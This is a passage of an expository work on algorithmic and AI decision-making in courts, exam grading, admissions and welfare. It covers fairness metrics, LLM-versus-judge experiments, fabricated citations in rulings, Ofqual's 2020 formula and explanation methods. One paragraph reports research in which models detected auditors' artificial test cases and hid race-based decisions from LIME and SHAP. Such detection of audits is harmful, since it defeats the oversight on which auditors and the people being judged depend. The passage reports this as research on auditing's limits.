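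The system has the same precision in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders, yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group on the left. Lowering that group's false positive rate to 17% would make one of the other two measures unequal. At the same precision, the system could catch only 26% of that group's reoffenders. To keep catching 60% of them, it would need a precision of 78%, which would require better information and make a flag stronger evidence against a person in that group than in the other. Unless the system catches nobody, all three measures can be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the system never flags anyone wrongly.

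Chouldechova's formula reproduces the Broward County figures. The higher rate of recorded reoffending among Black defendants would alone have made their false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.4. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants reduces the ratio by 15%, to 1.9. The larger share flagged is also partly due to the different reoffending rates, because a common cut-off flags a larger share of reoffenders in a group with higher average scores.

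A gap in false positive rates therefore does not by itself prove that a formula treats two groups differently. If the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, any imperfect score that is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each will produce such a gap.

Equal precision does not rule out bias either, because these tools predict arrests or charges, and some crimes lead to neither. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A model trained on those records will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier, and testing it against the same records will not reveal the error.

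The formula also doesn't determine which measure should be equal. If a flag sends people to jail, the false positive rate matters a great deal, because each false positive deprives someone of liberty. If a flag only triggers a text message about the next court date, a false positive does almost no harm, and the court may prefer to flag as many people as possible.

### Language models and judges on the same cases

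A risk score estimates only how likely one outcome is, while an LLM can read both sides' arguments and write a ruling. Researchers have therefore begun giving LLMs cases that judges decided in earlier experiments.

Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the newest of these comparisons, uses a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver has badly injured his passenger, and a court has valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

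In some versions the court is in Wyoming, where courts follow a plain rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it is in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, for instance by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

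OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, read the same materials 25 times in each of the eight versions. It chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more sympathetic party. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it applied the law of the shared home state regardless of what the court's own law required.

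The judges' choices had a pattern, even though their 52% is close to chance. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation. They also doubt that every departure in South Dakota was an error, because the standard there lets a court weigh several connections with each state.

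Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, so it gives the fairer comparison. Judges followed the law about 77% of the time on average across the four Wyoming versions, compared with 45% in South Dakota. GPT-5 still did better, but by much less than in the headline figures. On average, fewer than eight judges saw each version, and they had 50 minutes and no clerks. The 200 runs are repeated answers from one model, so they are evidence of its consistency and can't be treated as the answers of 200 judges.

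Sympathy mattered more in the earlier experiment, *Judge AI*. There, 31 federal judges and 91 law students had decided an appeal by an army chief convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent supporting the conviction, and others received one supporting reversal. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the tribunal.

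When the case combined the remorseful defendant with the precedent for conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 90% of the students and about 40% of the judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Telling GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges, and should influence it too, did not make it more lenient towards the remorseful defendant.

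Not all LLMs resist sympathy, however. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models, Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, Gemini 3 Pro did not, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one of its two settings. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it received only summaries of the longest documents. But by their own account, those details were in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received in full.

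Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is the worse judge because it resembles students, and few people would want students to replace professionals. This conclusion is hasty, because students may do better at one task, and the judges' departures from precedent are hard to attribute to wisdom. The judges upheld the remorseful man's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it did not, and three of the 31 wrote reasons that contradicted their own ruling.

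A stronger argument against the model is that following the law faithfully gives results only as good as the law. The Dutch Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit for years before reversing its position, and a system that always followed precedent would have kept taking back the full benefit. Both experiments also supplied the facts, while trial judges often have to decide which witnesses to believe.

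### Drafting rulings in China and Brazil

The largest known use of LLMs in courts is in China. Since June 2024, Shenzhen's courts have used a system that assists with civil, administrative and criminal cases. By September 2026 it had assisted with more than 600,000 cases, and 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying out its functions, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a system in Shenzhen that helps judges write judgments rather than decide cases itself. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment.

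The judge therefore still makes the decision, but having an LLM write the reasons weakens one of the checks on it. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that the argument does not work and change their minds. An LLM can usually produce fluent reasoning for either side, so a judge who starts from the wrong result may never notice the problem. The parties also receive reasons written after the decision was made.

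Time pressure makes this more worrying. Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three per working day, up by 249 from the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). These figures come from the court itself and don't show whether the rulings were as good as before.

China's Supreme People's Court has limited AI to an assisting role since 2022, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). The court also has its own language model, Faxin, which dates to November 2024 according to *AI for China’s Courts* (Sprick, 2026). In November 2026 the court was consulting on detailed rules for AI-assisted trials. It reported agreement in the consultation that judges should lead, technology should assist, and courts must not pursue efficiency alone.

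"Assistance" can still cover many tasks. Shanghai's "206" system supports judges and prosecutors from pre-trial detention to sentencing recommendations, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). A recommended sentence influences the outcome more directly than a draft that a judge requests after deciding the case.

Brazil turned to similar tools because of its backlog of about 80 million cases at the end of 2024. That December its Supreme Federal Court introduced MARIA, a generative AI system that drafts reports on appeals and summaries of rulings for the justices and their staff. It does not rule on appeals. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, adopted rules in 2025 that allow such tools but require human supervision.

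### Systems that propose an outcome

In 2022, the Estonian justice ministry denied 2019 press reports that the government was designing a robot judge for claims below €7,000. Because of those reports, Estonia often appears in lists of countries with robot judges. The ministry said it wanted to automate procedural steps, including parts of the payment-order procedure, a simplified way to collect debts that the debtor does not dispute. Estonian courts use speech recognition to transcribe hearings.

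In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside the courts, introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims, has the parties check the summaries, then assesses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs the final version.

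Here the software proposes who should win, unlike the Shenzhen system in the procedure that Liu and Li describe. How much the human arbitrator decides depends on how closely he or she examines the draft. Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard. The taxpayer whose note the IRS agent left out of her file would have noticed the omission at once if she had seen the summary. But construction firms choose this procedure and usually have lawyers, so their experience may be a poor guide to how it would work for tenants or benefit claimants.

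### Rulings with invented citations

American judges have had problems with a more limited use of AI, legal research. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025).

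A federal judge withdrew an opinion after a lawyer's letter pointed out fake quotes in it, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) instead credits the judge with finding the errors and keeping them out of American case law. By the time the lawyer pointed them out, shareholders in a related case had already cited the opinion as persuasive precedent, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025). An invented quotation can mislead more courts when it appears in a ruling than in a lawyer's brief, because other courts may treat the ruling as authority.

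The same month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case and quoted phrases that do not appear in the law. It also relied on declarations from four people who, an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that still cited a nonexistent case.

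Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was mistakenly put on the public docket before the usual review. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction he had later issued against the law and gave the case to another judge. It did not sanction him, whereas lawyers who file invented citations can face fines.

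Neals now forbids clerks and interns to use AI when drafting, and Wingate now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every cited case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Printing the cases would expose an invented one immediately, but it would not reveal that a real case had been misread.

Opposing lawyers, who had a strong incentive to look, caught the errors in both cases. Someone without a lawyer would be less likely to notice that a cited case does not exist. Two rulings are too few to show how common the problem is.

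The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and tells them to verify its output, as the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) described it to the Senate. Judges who ignore such advice are still immune from civil claims over their rulings. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant accused a Nevada state judge of relying wholly on AI for a ruling. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit in August 2026 because of this immunity, without examining whether the accusation was true, as Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports. Litigants can still raise the issue on appeal or in a disciplinary complaint, but they first have to find out that the judge used AI. The federal guidance only recommends that judges and their staff consider whether to disclose it.

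## How have formulas decided exam grades and university places?

In August 2020, school leavers across England complained that their exam grades judged them by the record of a group, as Eric Loomis had complained about his risk score. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic and told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to avoid a large rise in grades. Ofqual used a formula that relied heavily on the results of earlier pupils at the same school. It determined most A-level grades, which pupils normally earn in exams at 18 and which universities use to decide whom to admit. The formula involved no AI, and anyone with the data could have worked through it in a spreadsheet.

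### How the formula worked

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. In larger classes the formula used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. Ofqual cited research suggesting that teachers compare pupils more accurately than they predict grades.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation. It starts with the grades that the school's pupils achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusts them if this year's pupils did better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16:

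predicted share = past share + match rate × (share expected for this year's pupils − share expected for past pupils)

Each share is the percentage of pupils who reach a given grade or higher. The expected shares come from a national table of how pupils with similar GCSE results later did at A level. The match rate is the percentage of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could find, using this year's figure or the figure for earlier years, whichever is lower.

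In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had earned an A*, the top grade. Based on GCSE results, 6.5% of this year's pupils would be expected to earn one, compared with 5.2% of the earlier pupils. The match rate was 0.89, so the predicted share is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%, or three pupils in a class of 35. The top three in the teachers' ranking get an A*, the next five get an A, and lower grades are assigned in the same way. The pupil in last place fails because a few pupils in earlier years did.

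Finally, the exam boards adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to a prediction for the whole country. This could change the grades of pupils near a boundary.

### Why the best pupil could miss the top grade

Suppose none of a school's last 60 maths pupils got an A*, and this year's class of 20 did about as well in their GCSEs as those pupils had.

| Grade | Past 60 pupils | This year's 20 pupils | Places in the ranking |
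|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0 | None |
| A | 6 | 2 | 1–2 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 3–7 |
| C | 21 | 7 | 8–14 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 15–18 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 19–20 |

The pupil in first place gets an A, even if her teacher is certain that she would have earned an A*.

Outstanding GCSE results would not have helped her much. In Ofqual's sample table, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE got an A*, compared with 1.1% of those in the fourth tenth. If she is in the top tenth and takes the place of a pupil from the fourth, the expected number of A* grades in the class rises by 0.35, which is less than half a pupil, so the class still gets none. Her GCSE results improve the prediction for the class, but her own grade depends on her place in the ranking. She could still get an A* only if the national adjustment lowered the boundary far enough.

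Ofqual knew about this problem. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that it had worried about bright pupils at schools with poor past results (Ofqual, 2020). It estimated that the problem affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be some 1,400 of the 718,276 A-level grades, but it could not determine in advance which ones to change. Emails released under freedom-of-information law include a warning from before results day that the method would also hurt schools that were improving (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021).

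### The exemption for small classes

A handful of past pupils is too few to support a prediction, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either the current class or the number of past pupils is small:

size = 1 / (0.5 / current pupils + 0.5 / past pupils)

A school with three German pupils this year and nine in the previous three years has a size of 4.5. Pupils received their teachers' grades if the size was below 5, and those grades had no influence if it was above 15. A school with five current and 15 past pupils has a size of 7.5, so its teachers' grades counted for three-quarters of the prediction and the formula for one-quarter.

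Teachers' grades were generous on average, so pupils in small classes gained. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes, the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's national prediction. In maths, where only 9% of schools had small classes, the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

Small classes are common in private schools, and Ofqual acknowledged that the exemption had favoured them in particular.

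| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* under the formula | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| State comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| State selective | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools and comprehensives both received about 10% more top grades than the year before, while the colleges, which often teach large classes, received only 1.5% more. The London Economic reported that private schools had gained twice as much as comprehensives, which is true in percentage points.

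Ofqual could have offset the generosity nationally by marking down the larger classes. It decided not to, because pupils in those classes would then have received lower grades on account of other schools' lenient teachers. Taylor also argued that private schools would have had an even greater advantage if everyone had received their teachers' grades. The exemption could still have helped private schools, because he was comparing the formula with no standardisation at all.

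### Published, but hard to contest

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had submitted, usually by one grade, and raised 2.2%. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula on 17 August. Each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland withdrew similar models.

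HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) recounts that a committee of MPs asked Ofqual to publish the details of its grading method immediately, but that Ofqual refused because schools could then have calculated the grades before results day. Ofqual described its general approach on 21 July and published the full method with the results.

The pupil in the example could therefore have learned exactly why she had an A. But she had no exam paper to re-mark, and better work on her part would not have changed the school's past results. Ofqual warned that moving one pupil up the ranking would push another down, who would then need a right to appeal as well. The pupil in our example could not have moved up anyway, because she was already first.

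Pupils could also sit an exam in the autumn, but by then a university might have given their place to someone else. Taylor conceded that this option had in effect disappeared for many of them. He concluded that the public would not trust a grading process in which pupils could not affect the result by showing what they knew.

### Were the teachers' grades inflated?

Ofqual's main argument for adjusting teachers' grades was fairness between pupils, because some schools had graded more generously than others. It also argued that the grades were too high overall. Teachers had given an A or A* in 37.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 exams. That share typically changes by about one percentage point from one year to the next. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

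EdCentral reports that the share of top grades in England fell from 35.9% in 2022 to 26.5% in 2023, and *A-level results 2026* (Whittaker, 2026) gives a figure of 28.3% for 2026. The 2023 fall reflects Ofqual's instruction to exam boards to bring results close to those from before the pandemic, so it is weak evidence of how the pupils of 2020 would have done. The sudden jump in 2020 and the interviews are better evidence, and together they make it very likely that the 2020 grades were inflated.

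But knowing that grades are too high overall does not show which pupils' grades are too high. Suppose a teacher has ten pupils who would each get an A on a good day, but four of them would have slipped to a B in the exam. Nobody can know which four. Giving all ten an A produces too many As, while giving the four lowest-ranked pupils a B produces the right number but may well punish the wrong pupils.

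Ofqual tested its method on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 subjects, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade, excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. Ofqual considered the method about as reliable as exam marking. But the test assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, and one grade can decide whether a pupil gets into university. Although the formula misjudged some individuals, a later Ofqual analysis, reported by Schools Week (2020), found that the calculated grades would have followed the usual relationships between pupils' backgrounds and results slightly more closely than the final grades did.

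*UAE schools celebrate record A-level success and 100% pass rates* (Husain, 2026) reports that assessors in the United Arab Emirates used portfolios of pupils' work when conflict led to the cancellation of A-level exams in 2026. Portfolios let pupils cite their own work as evidence, though they don't solve the problem of generous marking.

### Parcoursup

French school leavers apply to university through a national platform called Parcoursup. Each programme ranks its applicants, and a national algorithm uses the rankings to send offers daily. The ministry publishes the algorithm's code, as it said in a reply to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. Parcoursup replaced a platform under which about 170 oversubscribed programmes chose students by lottery.

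The public code shows how rankings become offers, but refused applicants usually want to know why they were ranked so low. Many programmes used their own software to help rank applicants, and the student union UNEF called these tools "local algorithms". A 2018 law exempted them from disclosure to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. UNEF's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, told AEF info (*QPC Parcoursup*, 2020) that this reason was a decoy, because defining a calculation method is not part of deliberating about candidates.

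France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the exemption with a condition in its *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020). After examining its applications, a programme must publish the criteria it used and say whether it used an algorithm, according to AFP's *Parcoursup : les établissements du supérieur doivent publier les critères de sélection* (2020). Programmes now publish more than 11,000 such reports a year. In another reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry maintains that committees do not have to reveal everything, including any algorithmic processing.

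A list of criteria can omit the weights that decide who gets a place. Suppose one applicant has 15 out of 20 in maths and 12 in French, and another has 13 and 16. If maths counts for 70% and French for 30%, the first applicant wins by 14.1 to 13.9. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the second wins by 14.2 to 13.8. A programme using either set of weights could truthfully report that it considered marks in both subjects. Unlike the English pupils of 2020, applicants in France can improve their chances through their own marks, but they may never learn exactly how those marks counted.

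### Language models that read application essays

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, began using AI to score application essays in the 2025–26 admissions cycle. It had received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia instead dropped additional essays in 2026, which Georgia Tech said would simplify applying, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026).

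Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and an AI system now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The university says that only people make admissions decisions.

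Descriptions of Virginia Tech's essay-scoring software differ. Fortune (2025) describes a model trained on past essays and the scoring guide. In COWC's *College Admissions News*, Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge of enrolment, says the university moved to three LLMs that vote on each score. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the system for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement and FAQs give no error rates.

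Research on other models suggests that those tests should check whether a model avoids extreme scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared the scores that 18 LLMs and human raters gave to 1,000 essays, and found this pattern. Essays that people had given a 6 received an average of 4.0 from the models, and essays that people had given a 1 received 2.15. One model, Kimi-K2.6, gave almost the same average score as the human raters but still avoided the extremes, so comparing averages would have missed the problem.

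If Virginia Tech's system behaves similarly, it will often disagree with human readers who give very high or low scores, and a second person will read those essays. This check would be less useful if a tired reader gave an outstanding essay a middling score, because the AI would tend to agree. Having three models vote may not help either, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the models make. For 36 of the essays in the study, at least two-thirds of the models were two or more points away from the human score, though the human raters may have been wrong in some of those cases.

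Applicants who use AI to write may also have an advantage. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that LLM-based scoring tends to favour text written by GPT models over human writing.

Espinoza told Fortune that several colleges were interested in the technology but wary of a backlash. Each college would need to run its own tests, because *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement with human markers depends on the model, the instructions and the institution.

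*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes how an undergraduate research programme used LLMs to score applications against a detailed guide. Staff gave the models examples that people had already scored, and had to revisit these examples whenever the model version changed. Staff acknowledge that they compared the models' scores with human ones only informally. The models disagreed with one another more about weaker applicants, so a low score from a single model is a poor reason to leave an application unread.

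## Why is it hard to find out how a decision was made?

A French applicant may learn that a programme considered her marks in maths and French, but not how much each counted. Somebody on the committee knows, and a court could order the committee to tell her. If a neural network had ranked her instead, the committee could give her every number in it and still be unable to explain why she ranked so low.

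Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) outlines three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 paper on machine learning: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and the complexity of the model. In institutions, opacity also comes from chains of vendors and from rulebooks too large for anyone to follow.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Companies keep formulas secret to protect their products. Agencies withhold information to stop people from evading checks, and sometimes to avoid criticism. Equivant treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret, and the IRS left about half of its AI uses out of its public reports. Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to end, because the owner already has the information and only has to release it.

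Publishing a system's details does little for people who cannot read what is published. The French ministry puts Parcoursup's code online, but few school leavers can follow it, and the officials who answer their complaints may not be able to either. Applicants depend on a programmer, a journalist or a lawyer's expert to read it for them.

Burrell's third kind of opacity remains even when an expert has full access to the system. One of her examples is a spam filter that learns a weight for each word from past emails. A person might call a message spam because a stranger is promising money in return for bank details. The filter uses only a long list of weights, some of them for quite ordinary words. An expert can read every weight without finding anything a person would recognise as a reason. Neural networks are even harder to interpret because the effect of each input depends on the others.

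### Vendors and rulebooks

An agency often cannot explain a system because an outside company built it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian government's first AI register. Vendors had developed 38% of the systems and the government 43%. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, and the Canada School of Public Service used 33 suppliers.

Suppose a benefits office buys a program that summarises medical letters. The vendor built it on another company's LLM and wrote the model's instructions on what to look for. If a summary omits a diagnosis, the office has the letter, the vendor has the instructions and the LLM's developer has the model. None of them can trace the error alone, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

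Coded rules can be just as hard to follow as a learned model. For example, a discount might be open to families with an income of up to €20,000, plus €4,000 for each child in the household. Another rule, written years later for a different purpose, might exclude children with their own earnings from that count. A family with an income of €23,000 and one 17-year-old would qualify until the 17-year-old took a Saturday job, which would lower the family's limit to €20,000. Both rules are clear, but possibly nobody intended their combined effect.

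Real benefits software can contain thousands of such rules. Even 40 yes-or-no questions have more than a trillion combinations of answers, so testers can check only a tiny fraction of them. By contrast, a defence lawyer can redo a Public Safety Assessment score by hand, although its factors came from data. How easily people can follow a system depends on its size and how its parts interact, not only on whether a programmer or a training process produced it.

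Since 2017 Spanish electricity companies have had to use BOSCO, a government program with coded rules, to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. The company enters the household's details and must follow the green or red flag that BOSCO returns. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, BOSCO gives a reason if it cannot complete the check but none if it finds that the customer does not qualify. The court thought it reasonable not to send private details to an electricity company, but applicants had no other way to get the reasons.

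### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers have developed methods for explaining a single decision by a model that is too complex to read. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with £3,000 more income you would have been accepted". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017 to inform people without having to explain how the model works internally.

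Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least 600 points and calculates the score like this, with income and debts in thousands of pounds:

score = 430 + 4 × income − 6 × debts + 20 (if at least two years in the job)

An applicant earns £39,000, owes £3,000 and has been in her job for three years. Her score is 430 + 156 − 18 + 20 = 588, which is 12 points short. Earning £3,000 more would add 12 points, and so would paying off £2,000 of debt.

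This formula is simple enough to solve by hand. For a complex model, a program repeatedly changes the inputs and records the new score until it finds a small change that moves the score across the cut-off. The result gives the applicant a target, which the brief reasons in an American refusal letter do not.

The applicant has at least two correct counterfactuals, however, and the lender chooses which to send. Somebody has to decide how £1,000 of income compares with £1,000 of debt before a program can find the "smallest" change. Each counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If she gets the extra £3,000 by moving to a new employer, she gains 12 points, loses the 20 for time in the job and ends up with 580. A counterfactual can also hide an unlawful rule. If the lender had also deducted points for her nationality, it would still be true that £3,000 more income would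 have been enough.

### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a score among the factors that produced it. A popular approach uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains from cooperation among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them into SHAP, a widely used tool for explaining machine-learning models.

Suppose a welfare agency's model scores claimants' risk of fraud from 0 to 100. It gives 10 to claimants who have neither moved recently nor opened a new bank account, 20 to those who have only moved, 30 to those who have only opened an account, and 80 to those who have done both. A claimant who has done both scores 70 points higher than one who has done neither. To divide those 70 points between the two factors, the method adds the factors in each possible order and averages the points each one contributes.

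| Order | Points added by the move | Points added by the account |
|---|---|---|
| Move first | 10 | 60 |
| Account first | 50 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 40 |

The two values add up to 70. Shapley proved that only his method meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that factors with identical effects get equal shares.

As with the credit score that combined a short history with high card balances, a factor's share is not how much the claimant's score would have changed if only that factor had been different. The shares also depend on whom she is compared with. Her new account explains the whole 60-point difference between her and someone who had also just moved, while her move explains the whole 50-point difference between her and someone who had also just opened an account. Both calculations are correct, so an agency can truthfully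 give her either factor as the main reason.

Two factors have only four combinations to score, but 30 have over a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut. Different shortcuts can give different answers.

### When explanations and models disagree

Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues applied six explanation methods to the same models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that the methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no settled way to choose between the conflicting explanations and often relied on rules of thumb, such as using the method they knew best.

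The owner of a model can also manipulate the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided by race, but LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, attributed the decisions to harmless factors. These methods test a model on artificial cases, which often differ from real ones. The researchers trained their models to recognise the artificial cases and ignore race when deciding them. An auditor who sees only the owner's explanations can therefore miss deliberate discrimination.

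An accurate explanation of a model also doesn't show why the agency used that model. Suppose two models each judge 80 of 100 people correctly. If their mistakes fall on different people, they disagree about 40 of the 100, although they are equally accurate. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured such disagreement in the Florida data that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. One model was only one percentage point less accurate than the best model but gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice among nearly equally accurate models.

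For those people, part of the true reason for a high-risk rating is that a developer happened to pick one model over another. No counterfactual or Shapley value includes this. An agency could run several good models and send cases where their results differ to an official. It could also choose the model that treats groups most equally, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for important decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can read. Such models work best with tables of records, where simple models are often about as accurate as black boxes. COMPAS, for example, was no more accurate than a formula with two factors. Readable models help less when the evidence is a doctor's letter, because no readable formula can take in free text as an LLM does.

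### Public registers

A person can ask for an explanation only if she knows that a system was involved. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first governments to publish registers of their algorithms. *Government automated-decision-making*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports roughly 80 active registers worldwide, most of which give little information.

Canada's federal register of AI systems, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Of these systems, 86% are intended for government employees, and 44% were still in development. Das and colleagues found that the entries describe what a system can do and how much time it should save, but rarely how staff learn to use it, how often it makes mistakes or what an official may do when its output looks wrong. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the system's data.

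The missing information matters most for systems with serious effects on people. The Canada Border Services Agency's name-matching program, SSAName3, ranks possible matches and helps flag high-risk travellers. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Its entry barely explains whether officers have to act on a match or can ignore it, which a traveller stopped because her name resembles someone else's would want to know. Another entry describes software that verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met" without listing the criteria.

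Canada also requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues found that the register mentions few completed assessments. They also cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4% had a public assessment. Some of these tools may not have needed one, so a missing assessment does not necessarily mean that an agency broke the rules.

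Immigration officers use Chinook to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, but the register does not list it under that name. The immigration department has described Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool without AI, which would explain its absence. That distinction makes little difference to a student whose permit an officer refused with the tool's help. A register of all algorithmic decision systems would cover tools like Chinook, whether or not they count as AI.

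Das and colleagues read the register's entries but did not inspect the systems, so they cannot tell whether an agency that omits staff training from its entry also fails to provide it. Their evidence about what the public can find out is strong because they examined the entire register.

### SyRI, the system a court could not check

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for "system risk indication", to combine records from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It was separate from the risk model the tax authority used in the childcare benefits scandal. Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

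The government had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or the indicators in it, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. The claimants suspected that SyRI used self-learning methods, which the government denied. The court could not tell who was right because it had not seen the model either, but it found that the law left room for such methods.

According to a summary by the University of Antwerp, the court accepted that fighting fraud could justify using a very wide range of data, but objected that the law lacked sufficient safeguards and gave no verifiable information about the model or its risk factors. The law also did not require the government to tell people when it had flagged them, so they might never know there was anything to challenge. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

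The court had no way to test whether SyRI had flagged the wrong people, so it did not find that it had. It faulted the government for the lack of any way to check, and did not require the claimants to prove errors they could not see.

### BOSCO and the source code

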